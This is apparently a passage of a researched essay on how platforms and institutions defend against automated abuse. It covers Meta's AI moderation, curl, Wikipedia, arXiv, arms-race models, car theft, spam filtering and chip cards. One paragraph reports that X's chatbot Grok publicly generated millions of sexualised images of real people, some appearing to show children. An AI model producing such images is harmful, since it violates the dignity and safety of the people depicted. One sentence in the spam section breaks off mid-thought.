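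Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside moderation companies, such as Accenture, and more on advanced AI. It promised to switch only where AI consistently did better than its current methods, and to keep people for the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. By June, AI was already doing half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, adds that Meta expected AI to do more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year, and expected to save billions of dollars annually. Meta disputes that cost was the reason. The company trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions, so it will presumably still need people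 to make new decisions when slang or rules change.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, and that AI moderation removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That rise fits the employees' account but doesn't prove it, because the group can count only the cases it hears about.

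EU law does little to prevent the shift away from human review. The Digital Services Act sets no staffing levels and allows automated moderation, though *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* notes that platforms should have qualified staff overseeing complaints.

A company partly decides how much moderating it has to do. In January 2025 Meta told its automated systems to look only for serious violations, such as drugs and terrorism, and to review lesser ones only when users reported them, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. A Danish report, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, cites an estimate by Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 as a result of such changes. Meta's policy reduced the volume far more than any new tool is likely to.

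### How well the newer tools work

Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If reviewers get ten of every 100 decisions wrong, the models would get 8.7 wrong, but if cheap AI led Meta to make twice as many decisions, it would make more mistakes in total. In earlier tests, Meta's AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer errors, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The employees' complaints could still be accurate, since the models could do well on average but badly in smaller languages or on political satire.

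In 2025 the advertising technology company Zefr compared how well language models and human reviewers could identify which of 1,500 videos advertisers would want to avoid. The people scored 0.98 and the best model 0.91 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. But the people cost dozens of times more than the cheapest models. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap in quality has probably shrunk or disappeared.

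People are bad at recognising AI-made images and video. Microsoft reported in 2025 that more than 12,000 people who judged real and AI-generated pictures in its online quiz were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its own detector was right more than 95% of the time, but detectors often do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., March 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online. Their scores were about 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained forensic analysts.

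Even a perfect detector of AI-made videos would only partly help moderators identify harmful content, because many AI-made videos are harmless and many harmful videos are real.

### Limits, labels and notes

A platform can slow the spread of a message without judging it. WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, so it can't check them for rumours. Since 2020 it has let users forward a message to only one chat at a time once people have passed it along five or more times. The limit slows true messages as much as false ones. WhatsApp said the spread of these frequently forwarded messages fell by 70% after the change.

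The same idea could make human review affordable on a public platform. Suppose TikTok required a person to check each video before it could pass 10,000 views, and one video in 1,000 reached that limit. Moderators would have to check about 464,000 videos a day, which would take about 720 people working five-day weeks at the Colombian pace. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented. The rule would delay popular clips, and it would do nothing about material that harms somebody even if only ten people see it, such as a home address or an intimate photograph.

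Identity and reputation rules make each fake account harder to set up. A platform can demand a verified phone number, a payment or a history of good contributions before it lets somebody post widely. Criminals can buy or steal established accounts, so the rules deter them little if those accounts are cheap. Much of the burden falls on honest people who need anonymity, such as dissidents or people hiding from a violent partner.

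Provenance labels shift work from the platforms that would have to detect AI content to the tools that make it. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or an AI generator attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and anyone can check whether the record has changed since. TikTok (2025) reported that creators labelled more than 8.7 million AI videos in the first half of the year and that it labelled about 5.5 million automatically. A screenshot does not carry the record, so a missing label proves nothing about a file's origin. Platforms can also ignore the labels. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in the description.

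On X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a similar system in 2025. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that year that a post got 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared on it. But most proposed notes never appear, and those that do often arrive after most of the post's spread has already happened. In July 2025, X began letting AI programs draft notes, which people still rate, so even this alternative now uses some AI.

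### Restricting the generator

A company that runs an image generator can stop abuse before there is anything to moderate. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some of which appeared to show children. That is roughly 190 images a minute. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened an investigation.

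X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the abuse possible. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. This product change could prevent more of these images than moderators could have removed, without victims having to find and report them first.

The change was incomplete, since reporters still obtained such images from Grok weeks later. A company can switch off image editing without AI, but to keep the feature and refuse only abusive requests, it needs a program that can recognize them, which in practice means AI. As Nouri pointed out, a company's safeguards also don't bind anyone who uses an open model. Restricting Grok still mattered because Grok had made image editing available to millions of people who would never have installed such a tool.

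### curl, Wikipedia and arXiv

Small volunteer communities can't hire thousands of moderators or build their own AI, so they are a good test of whether defenders have any choice but to use AI.

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws, and it had paid out over $100,000 in all. By 2025 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, was complaining about reports that chatbots had written, which described convincing flaws that didn't exist. Fewer than one report in 20 that year turned out to be a real vulnerability. Stenberg said that each report occupied three or four people for anything from half an hour to three hours. With three people for an hour each, the team would spend about 60 hours for every real flaw.

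The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. This is a structural defence, because a false report can no longer earn money, but it also leaves honest researchers unpaid. By the spring Stenberg was describing less junk but many more good reports, often of flaws found with AI, all of which volunteers still had to read. Models had become much better at finding flaws in the same months, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from ending the payments.

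On English Wikipedia, editors normally discuss a doubtful article for a week before an administrator deletes it, while a chatbot can write one in seconds. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page immediately if it shows clear signs that its author posted AI text without checking it, such as references to works that don't exist or phrases in which the chatbot addresses its user. Anybody can check these signs, unlike a detector's score, but the rule misses anyone who removes the obvious traces. In March 2026, editors went further and banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as copy-editing one's own text. That ban depends mostly on editors' honesty.

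arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before journals review them, tightened its entry rules. Its computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. In October 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. From January 2026, a university email address was no longer enough for a first-time author, who also needed an earlier paper on the site or an endorsement from an established author. In effect, arXiv passed some of the work of checking to journals and endorsers, who have only so much time either. The new rules are also hardest on researchers without connections, whom an open archive had helped most.

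### The price in openness

None of the three communities had to buy AI to cope, but each became a little less open. Wikipedia changed the least, since its deletion rule doesn't affect people who check their own references. curl stopped offering rewards but still accepts submissions. arXiv's rules turn away some honest newcomers before anyone reads their work, though they can still post their papers on personal websites.

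That last point matters when judging a larger platform. In some countries, people who lose access to Facebook also lose their customers, their local news and most of their audience, so an identity check that would be a nuisance on arXiv could silence them. Wrongful removal by AI can do the same, and at the error rates Facebook reports, it would happen to far more people than any sensible posting limit would affect. A cap that stops an account from posting 500 videos a day, for example, would affect almost no honest users.

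Large platforms have a reason to dislike such limits because they earn money from volume. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, points out that Meta's moderation problem follows from its decisions to grow so large and add so many features, and sees no realistic prospect of the company shrinking to a manageable size. At its present size, Meta needs AI to search for harmful posts. But people outside the company, including those whose posts it wrongly removes, bear much of the harm from its growth and had no part in deciding how large it should be.

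## How one defender's adoption puts pressure on the next

A company's defences can also harm outsiders by diverting attacks to them. Premise 5, that waiting makes things worse, depends on this kind of displacement. Economists studied the same problem in car theft and computer viruses long before chatbots, and their work helps to show when the pressure to adopt exists and whether defenders gain anything by giving in to it.

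### A game with two defenders

Suppose an attacker will attack one of two similar firms. The attack costs the victim 10 units of money, and defensive AI costs 3. The attacker picks the less protected firm, or chooses at random if the two are equally protected. The table gives one firm's expected cost.

| | Other firm has no AI | Other firm has AI |
|---|---|---|
| This firm has no AI | 5 | 10 |
| This firm has AI | 3 | 8 |

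If both firms adopt the AI, each expects to lose 8, which is the AI's price of 3 plus an even chance of losing 10. The chance stays even because the AI can only move the attack to the other firm, never stop it. Each firm saves 2 by adopting, whatever the other does, so both adopt, and each firm's expected loss rises from 5 to 8.

Now suppose AI stops a fraction f of attacks when both firms have it. Each firm's expected cost becomes 3 + 5(1 − f), which is less than 5 only if f is above 0.6. At 0.8 each firm expects to lose 4, so both gain. At 0.3 each expects to lose 6.5, so both would have been better off without AI.

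But each firm would adopt at any value of f, including zero. Pressure from other defenders can therefore force firms to buy something that leaves them all worse off, and a high adoption rate is not evidence that the AI works.

The pressure takes longer to build in a larger group. In the earlier invoice example, only the last three of the ten firms felt it. With ten firms, "nobody adopts" and "everybody adopts" are both stable, and a regulator's rule or a supplier's discount could move the group from one to the other.

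A non-AI defence can remove the pressure. Suppose the two firms adopt a call-back rule that costs 1 and stops nine in ten attacks. A firm that received every attack would now lose only 1 on average, so it would not pay 3 for AI that sends the attacks elsewhere. This works only if the rule reduces the total remaining loss below the price of the AI. The telephone rule in the invoice example did not do this for the last firm.

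### When protection helps the neighbours

In this game, one firm's protection can only hurt the other. But if a virus spreads from a company's computers to its suppliers, a company that keeps the virus out also protects them. It earns nothing for doing so, so it tends to spend too little on security. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) models both effects. Each member of a network chooses a security level, which is its probability of resisting infection. An infected member passes the virus to every member connected to it that fails to resist.

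In one example, attacks land at random on a hub and four outer members linked only to it. If each member chooses its own protection, the outer members can settle on full protection and the hub on 0.2, because a hub with immune neighbours is at little risk. The group would do better to protect the hub fully and the others at 0.2. Expected infections would rise from 0.16 to 0.64, but security would cost much less. If each infection counts as a loss of 1, the total cost would fall from about 1.44 to 1.04. So a group can buy too much protection, and put it in the wrong places, even when nobody is diverting attacks.

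Overspending becomes more likely when the attacker sees everyone's security and chooses a target. Suppose two members are unconnected and the attacker can aim for free. If their security is equal, either can escape the attack completely by adding a little more. If one is ahead, it can save money by cutting back until it is barely ahead, so their spending never settles. When aiming costs the attacker something, spending does settle, but it can still be too high. In an example with two connected members, each chooses a security level of 0.66 when 0.63 would be best for both. If precise aiming is very expensive, attacks land almost at random and the members spend too little again. Acemoglu and colleagues call the overspending case an "arms race", which here is between defenders.

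AI probably makes it easier to aim attacks, since a simple prompt was enough to identify a target's suppliers in Abnormal AI's demonstration. In this model, easier aiming pushes defenders towards overspending. But the model's attacker can make only one attack, and protecting one defender shifts less of the risk to others when attacks are almost free.

### Why defensive AI can encourage AI attacks

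Attackers also change their methods, and *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models how. In its model, the probability of a breach is the attacker's strength divided by the combined strength of attacker and defender, so an attacker of strength 1 has a one-in-five chance against a defender of strength 4. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does. It also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by finding messages that a filter lets through, which helps the attacker only if the defender uses AI.

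Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker's strength is 1, the defender's is 1 plus the number of units of AI it has bought, and the attacker's chance of success is its share of their combined strength. Without defensive AI, the attacker succeeds half the time, and there is no defensive AI to weaken. With 3 units, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time, and halving the AI's effect raises this to 29%. With 30 units, halving the effect raises it only from 3% to 6%. A moderate investment in defensive AI therefore gives the attacker a reason to invest in beating it, while a very large one makes doing so less worthwhile.

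The outcome depends on how effectively the attacker's AI weakens the defence. If it is only slightly effective, the attacker gives up on AI once the defender has bought a moderate amount. If it is highly effective, both sides keep spending heavily.

Two of Bono's results weaken Premise 5. First, under fairly mild conditions, the contest reaches the same outcome wherever it starts, so a defender that waits suffers more breaches in the meantime but does not fall permanently behind. Second, defensive AI could have provoked attackers into adopting AI while AI attack tools had a high starting cost, because a well-defended target made that cost worth paying. He takes the starting cost to be about zero now, so attackers will use AI whatever defenders do, and a defender gains nothing by holding back to avoid provoking them.

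### Bono's arms race ratio

Bono summarises the balance at the start of the contest, before either side has invested, in one ratio:

R0 = αN^ρ / (δ0·s·(1 + γ(N − 1)))

R0 is the effect on security of the attacker's first unit of AI, divided by the effect of the defender's first unit. When R0 is below 1, the defender's first unit has the larger effect.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How much the first unit of the attacker's AI strengthens an attack |
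| N | How many systems the attacker can try, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts |
| ρ | How thinly the defender's attention spreads as N grows, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a fixed team splits its time equally) |
| δ0 | How effective the defender's AI is before attackers adapt to it |
| s | How many warning signs the defender can collect and process |
| γ | How far a warning sign on one system helps detection on the others, from 0 to 1 |

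The bracket at the end represents what the defender knows about each system, which is that system's own warning signs plus a share γ of those from the other N − 1 systems. A login from a new country and a new rule that forwards someone's email might each look harmless to separate tools, but a defender that connects them would probably investigate.

Suppose α is 0.5, δ0·s is 1, N is 10 and ρ is 1. If the defender shares no signals between its systems, γ is 0 and R0 is 0.5 × 10 / 1 = 5, so the attacker's first unit does five times as much as the defender's. At γ = 0.5, R0 is 5 / 5.5, or about 0.91. At γ = 1, it is 5 / 10 = 0.5, the same as if the defender had only one system to protect. R0 equals 1 when γ is about 0.44, so in this example defenders gain a lot from even partial sharing.

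In the formula, a defence that uses no AI can also lower R0. With no sharing, a company that cuts its exposed systems from ten to two brings R0 down from 5 to 1. Bono lists reducing exposure as one of the defender's options, though the paper is mostly about sharing signals.

R0 compares units of AI, not money, so a ratio below 1 does not mean that defence is cheaper. It also leaves out how likely a breach was to begin with, so a hospital with excellent basic security and one with none can have the same R0. The ratio rises as the defender invests, because the attacker then has more to wear down, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose it.

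Good signal-sharing may also change how attackers work. In an extension of the model, Bono finds that above a certain level of sharing, an attack across several systems leaves too many clues to be worthwhile, and the attacker retreats to simpler attacks on one system. The attacker then switches methods instead of victims, and the simpler attacks are at least less powerful. An attacker such as a state's spy agency, if it was after a very valuable target, would keep pursuing that target with different tactics.

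### Too much private defence, too little shared detection

Bono also proposes that the market misallocates spending on defensive AI. Companies spend too much on protecting themselves, because some of what they buy only diverts attacks to others, and too little on detecting attacks together. If a gang tries the same trick once on each of 50 companies, no single company sees a pattern, but a shared system could reveal one. Each company that contributes its data pays the full cost of doing so, while all 50 benefit. A government that could redirect the money would move some of it from private defence to shared detection.

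Bono says that he argues for this part and does not derive it. The formal model has only one defender, and γ describes how well that organisation connects its own systems. The overspending half resembles a result that Acemoglu and colleagues derive under stated conditions. The shared-detection half rests on the standard economic reasoning about public goods, which people can enjoy without paying for them. That reasoning doesn't establish how much detection would improve, and companies hesitate to share data for legal and competitive reasons. A supplier that already sees data from thousands of customers can do some of the pooling itself, which gives it an advantage over smaller rivals.

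### When both sides keep investing

Whether AI adoption by both attackers and defenders eventually helps defenders may depend on how far it goes. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides increase their efforts. In their simplest case, software contains a fixed number of flaws, each side finds them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed.

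Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, they will have about one in common, leaving the attacker with 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defensive line has gaps until it is dense enough to close them.

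The flaw model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. New code adds flaws, which helps the attacker. Nobody knows how many flaws the world's software contains, so the recent record numbers of patches don't show whether defenders are in the first or second half of the race.

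Gains in detection don't accumulate the way repairs do. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model attackers and defenders who both keep improving. In their model, defenders have to improve detection again each time attackers improve, whereas removing a dangerous function protects against every later attacker. They also find that an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by concentrating on irreversible harm, and that connected institutions spend too little on prevention. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and they have not yet fitted the model to real data.

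### Hidden trackers and visible locks

The best-known field evidence on displacement comes from car theft. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police can switch on remotely once the owner reports a theft. Cars with Lojack carry no sticker, so a thief can't tell which ones have it. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) tested whether Lojack affected theft in general by using the fact that it reached different American cities in different years.

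Car theft fell sharply in big cities after Lojack arrived, including for cars without it. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, every three Lojacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Boston's car theft rate fell by 50%, though other causes may have contributed. Other crimes did not noticeably change, so thieves do not seem to have switched to crimes such as burglary.

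The owner of a car with a Lojack received less than 10% of the benefit, and other car owners in the area received most of the rest. Ayres and Levitt concluded that people would buy far too few Lojacks. Insurers offered discounts, but these were much smaller than the benefit to other people justified.

Visible locks give the opposite incentive. The Club is a visible bar that locks the steering wheel, and a thief who sees one can walk to the next car. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures* (Schneier, 2005) quotes the Yale economist Barry Nalebuff as saying of car theft that the Club "just shifts it to the next person". Nalebuff offers reasoning rather than a measurement, but a Mexican case supports him. Ford fitted Lojack to some of its models in four Mexican states and advertised which ones, so thieves knew what to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto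 Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the fitted cars fell by 48%, and that additional thefts of the same models in states without Lojack offset 18% of that reduction.

An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), put the displacement at nearly 100%. The size of that revision shows how hard displacement is to measure, even with good records. The draft also found that thieves avoided the fitted models just as much three years later, when only about 40% of owners still paid for the tracking. If attackers can't tell who is protected, not everyone needs protection.

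Visible protection also displaces less when nearly everybody has it. In Britain, new cars fell from 20.9% of the cars that thieves took in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, after steering column locks had become standard on them, and thieves moved to older cars. West Germany required the locks on old cars as well, and *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) found that the fall in theft there lasted for decades. Engine immobilisers similarly had little effect until most cars had them, according to Webster's summary of a Home Office report. In terms of the two-firm game, f was high once everyone had the lock, because the lock made thefts fail instead of only moving them.

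### Which kinds of defensive AI are like the Club?

AI that finds software flaws is more like Lojack than the Club, because the repair protects every user who installs it. Attackers may switch to other software, but they can't simply move to another user who has the update.

A bank's screening model can divert crime to other banks, much as the Club, a steering-wheel lock, can divert thieves to other cars. Criminals can't see the model, but they can see which payments it blocks, and they commonly test stolen cards with tiny purchases. If they learn that one bank blocks most attempts, they can concentrate on another bank's customers. But if the first bank also identifies the account that receives the stolen money and tells the other banks, it protects their customers too, so the same AI can reduce crime instead of diverting it.

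How much one company's email filter pushes attackers toward other companies depends on how the attackers choose their victims. A gang that sends fake invoices by the million doesn't choose carefully, so one company's filter probably diverts very little of the fraud to others. A gang that spends a week on each target will notice when its messages go unanswered, and has a reason to move on to an easier company.

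AI that monitors a network for intruders resembles Lojack in that an attacker outside usually doesn't know what monitoring is in place. But network monitoring seldom leads to an arrest, particularly when the attackers live in a country that won't extradite them. The arrest rate for thefts of cars with Lojack was three times as high as for other cars, and police in Los Angeles used it to break up 53 chop shops, where criminals dismantled stolen cars. If an AI attack costs $168 and the only penalty for being caught is having to start again, hidden monitoring will do little to discourage attacks on other companies.

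Hidden protection doesn't have to use AI. A company can create a fake administrator account that no employee has a reason to use, and set an alarm to sound if anyone logs in. An attacker who knows that some companies do this has to be more careful at every company.

Social media platforms can divert abuse more easily than universities can, because people can often repost on one platform what another has removed.

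### Measuring displacement by defensive AI

The theoretical papers above show that displacement is possible, but they don't measure how much of it defensive AI causes. Acemoglu and colleagues don't test their model on real attacks, and neither does Bono. The car studies do measure displacement, but of thieves who had to be physically near the next car. Online attackers can reach a new victim without travelling, which should make displacement easier. However, they can often attack both victims at once, in which case they don't need to switch from one to the other.

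The rise in British losses to scam payments abroad comes closer to showing that banks' AI monitoring moves fraud elsewhere. But the rise can't show how much fraud AI moved, because banks had also added other checks, and the reimbursement rule, which doesn't cover payments abroad, gave them less reason to protect those payments.

Gonzalez-Navarro's method would be a better test. Researchers would need a group of companies that adopted the same AI tool on known dates, for reasons unrelated to recent attacks, such as a deal between the supplier and a trade association. They would then count attacks on similar companies without the tool, before and after those dates. The count would have to include failed attempts as well as losses, since a company that loses more money may be receiving more attacks or defending itself less well. Cyber insurers and card networks probably have some of the necessary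 records, because they deal with victims both with and without the tool.

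## Arms races that concentrated supply: spam filters and bot checks

Displacement is hard to measure, but anyone can check which companies handle email, because every internet domain publishes the name of the server that receives its mail. Email filters and bot checks are two of the oldest contests between automated abuse and automated defence, so they are a good test of whether arms races predictably make defenders dependent on a few suppliers. In both cases, a handful of companies now do work that many organisations used to do themselves. Abuse is one explanation, but these companies also offered cheap, convenient services that people might have chosen anyway.

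### How spam filters learned

Early spam filters followed hand-written rules, such as blocking any message with "free money" in the subject line. Spammers could guess the rules and word their messages to avoid them. In the early 2000s programmers turned to statistical filters, which learn from mail that users have already sorted.

A spam filter can judge a message by how often its words appear in spam and in honest mail. Suppose "refinance" appears in one spam message in 50 and one honest message in 5,000, making it 100 times as common in spam, while "Tuesday" is ten times as common in honest mail. If spam and honest mail are equally common and the words occur independently, a message containing both is 100 / 10 = 10 times as likely to be spam as not. People could train such a filter on their own mail with a home computer, so a mortgage broker's filter would soon learn that "refinance" is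 normal. Spammers responded with misspellings, paragraphs copied from novels, and text inside images.

Large webmail companies could also learn from millions of people clicking "report spam". Suppose a spammer sends a new message to ten million addresses, one recipient in 1,000 reports it, and a filter needs 100 reports to recognise it. A company that hosts 30% of the addresses gets 100 reports after about 100,000 deliveries and can block the other 2.9 million copies. A company that hosts one address in 10,000 receives 1,000 copies and gets about one report, so it learns almost nothing from its own users.

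Google says its filters are AI-powered, stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and block nearly 15 billion messages a day (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). The company doesn't explain how it counts the spam it misses.

Rao and Reiley (2012) concluded in *The Economics of Spam* that economies of scale in stopping spam had helped concentrate email among a few providers.

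Spam costs everyone else far more than it earns the spammers. In the published version of their paper, Rao and Reiley put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for every dollar earned, three times the ratio they give for car theft, and it would be higher if the cost, like the revenue, were counted worldwide. Because spammers earned so little, cutting off their income looked more promising than adding more filters, and researchers later targeted the banks that handled their card payments.

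Operators of small mail servers can subscribe to shared lists of known spammers, or send their incoming mail through a specialist filtering company that pools data from thousands of customers. So although spam gives large filters an advantage, the company that filters the mail doesn't have to be the one that provides the mailbox.

### Why sending became harder than receiving

Mail providers also track the reputation of each internet address that sends mail, and may refuse everything from an address, or a whole block of neighbouring addresses, that has sent spam. This takes much less computation than analysing each message, but it can block mail from people who have done nothing wrong.

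Carlos Fenollosa ran a mail server from 1999 until 2022. He wrote in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) that he gave up because other providers no longer delivered his messages. He had set up the usual authentication, got full marks from a testing service, and sent no spam from his address in ten years. He blamed blocklists that cover whole blocks of addresses, so that one user's spam counts against everyone in the block. Some providers, he wrote, delete such mail without telling the sender or the recipient. He also accused the large companies of doing this deliberately to weaken competitors, but partly withdrew the accusation in a footnote.

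Fenollosa's own spam filter worked well enough, but other defenders' filters forced him out. This pressure differs from the displacement of attacks because he needed people with better protection to accept his email, not better protection of his own.

His is one man's experience, though others report the same trouble. A reader who runs two mail servers for his family told Alexander Berezin's namesake project

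## Arms races changed by redesign: chip cards, car immobilisers and spammers' banks

Spam filters and bot checks need constant updating, but in three long contests defenders got further by changing something the criminals depended on. Card companies replaced the magnetic stripe with a chip, European governments required immobilisers in cars, and software makers had spammers' bank accounts closed.

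### Chip cards

The data on a magnetic stripe is the same for every payment. A criminal who reads it once, for example with a device hidden in a cash machine, can copy it onto a blank card, and a shop's terminal can't distinguish the copy from the original. Banks could only look for payments that seemed unusual for the customer.

A chip card contains a secret key that never leaves the chip. At each purchase the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number, and the chip uses its key to turn them into a code. The bank has the same key, repeats the calculation and approves the payment only if the codes match. A criminal who records the exchange gets a code that works only for that payment.

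Shops had little reason to buy chip terminals while the bank that issued the card paid for most fraud with copied cards. Visa and Mastercard therefore moved the loss to whichever side, shop or bank, had not adopted chips, from 2005 in Britain and from October 2015 in the United States. Under that rule, a shop that would lose $3,000 a year to copied cards recovers the price of a $500 terminal in two months.

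The UK Payments Administration, then the industry's trade association, recorded these losses on British cards. Most shops switched to chip and PIN between 2004 and 2006.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied cards | £129.7m | £169.8m | £47.6m |
| Lost and stolen cards | £114.4m | £54.1m | £44.4m |
| Cards stolen in the post | £72.9m | £10.2m | £8.4m |
| Payments without the card | £150.8m | £328.4m | £226.9m |

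The PIN probably explains most of the fall in the second and third rows, since a thief who takes a card from a bag rarely knows it. Copying, which the chip was supposed to stop, was worse in 2008 than before the change. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) explains that the cards still had a magnetic stripe as a fallback. Customers were also typing their PINs into far more terminals, so a criminal who tampered with one could collect both the stripe data and the PIN. As British cash machines stopped accepting the stripe, criminals used their copies abroad. Fraud abroad still cost £93.9 million in 2010, about a quarter of all losses on British cards.

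The American results were similar. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Visa, which had pushed shops to install chip terminals, reported a much larger fall, of 87% by March 2019, in losses to copied cards at American shops that had installed them. Its figure leaves out the places where the stripe still worked. A reader who had worked on card-authorisation software listed some of these in a comment on Schneier's *Chip Cards Fail to Reduce Credit Card Fraud in the US* (2018), including petrol pumps and shops that still read the stripe on a chip card.

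It is hard to say how much remote fraud the chip caused. Criminals who could no longer print working cards from stolen numbers had a reason to use the numbers online, but online shopping was growing quickly anyway, and fraud would have grown with it. When Anderson and several of the same colleagues repeated their study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

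Machine-learning screening also improved in these years, so it may explain some of the fall in copying. The chip made screening less necessary at the till but more necessary online, where the chip gives no protection. British losses on remote payments fell by 31% between 2008 and 2010, as more online shops screened orders and asked for an extra password. Card payments therefore still depend on AI, but for a narrower task than if anyone could print a working card.

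### Engine immobilisers

Car thieves used to hot-wire the ignition. An immobiliser keeps the engine from starting unless it detects the right key. Down To Earth's *Not so easy* (1996) describes a version from Siemens that works much like a chip card. The car sends a random number to the key, the key computes a response using a secret code, and the engine starts only if the response is right. A thief who intercepts one response can't reuse it.

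The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimated that the device reduced car theft in the Netherlands by 40%, after allowing for thieves who turned to unprotected cars. The study used records of every car stolen in the country between 1995 and 2008 to compare 24 models before and after each got the device. This comparison is unusually good evidence because the rule took the choice away from owners. If owners had chosen, those most afraid of theft would have bought the most protection, and immobilisers might have looked useless or even harmful.

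The shift to older cars was large. According to the coefficients in an earlier draft, *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), thieves were about half as likely to steal a car with the device as a similar car without it, partly because theft of the unprotected cars rose by roughly 30%, though this estimate is imprecise. (The draft gives 72% and 26%, but these are differences in logarithms, which approximate percentages poorly when they are large.) For some years immobilisers put other people's cars at more risk, unlike the hidden trackers that Ayres and Levitt studied, which protected them. Thieves could guess which cars had immobilisers, partly because Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is.

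The rule still cost much less than the thefts it prevented. About one Dutch car in 200 was stolen each year, so a car had roughly a 7% chance of being stolen over its 14.5-year life. Cutting that by 40% prevents about one theft for every 34 cars. At €50 a car, preventing one theft cost about €1,700, while other researchers put the cost of a car theft to society at €5,000 or more.

The benefit went mostly to owners of cheap cars. Theft of the two cheapest classes fell by about half, while theft of executive cars fell by an estimated 15%, too little to distinguish from no change. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that joyriders gave up more easily than professionals, who could steal the key or take the car away on a truck. Professionals took about ten years to learn to bypass the immobiliser itself, by reprogramming the car's electronics.

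Replacing nearly every car on the road takes about 25 years, so the full effect arrived slowly, and more slowly still where no rule required immobilisers. By 2010 almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, but only about a third of American cars did. Kia and Hyundai left immobilisers out of many of the cars they sold in America until 2021, and thefts of these cars jumped after social media videos showed how to start one with a USB plug. Farrell and Brown (2016) list studies from five countries, including the United States, that link better vehicle security to falling theft.

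### Closing spammers' bank accounts

A spammer who advertises pills or pirated software needs a way to send messages, a web address, a server, a supplier and a bank that accepts card payments. Filters interfere only with the sending. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders. The card records showed which bank received each payment. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

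The banks were a good target because spammers relied on only a few and could not easily replace them. Web address registration was also concentrated, with one Russian company registering almost 40% of the spammers' addresses, but a new address could cost under a dollar and was available almost at once. A new merchant account takes days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accept such customers. Those that do often hold back a tenth of the seller's revenue for months to cover refunds and fines, and the seller can lose this money if the bank closes the account.

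Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse payments to the spammers' banks. In practice, companies whose brands the sellers were copying began to complain to the card networks. An investigator buys something from a seller's site, and the payment record identifies the seller's account. The card network then warns the bank that holds the account, which has to act or face escalating fines, as Krebs (2012) describes.

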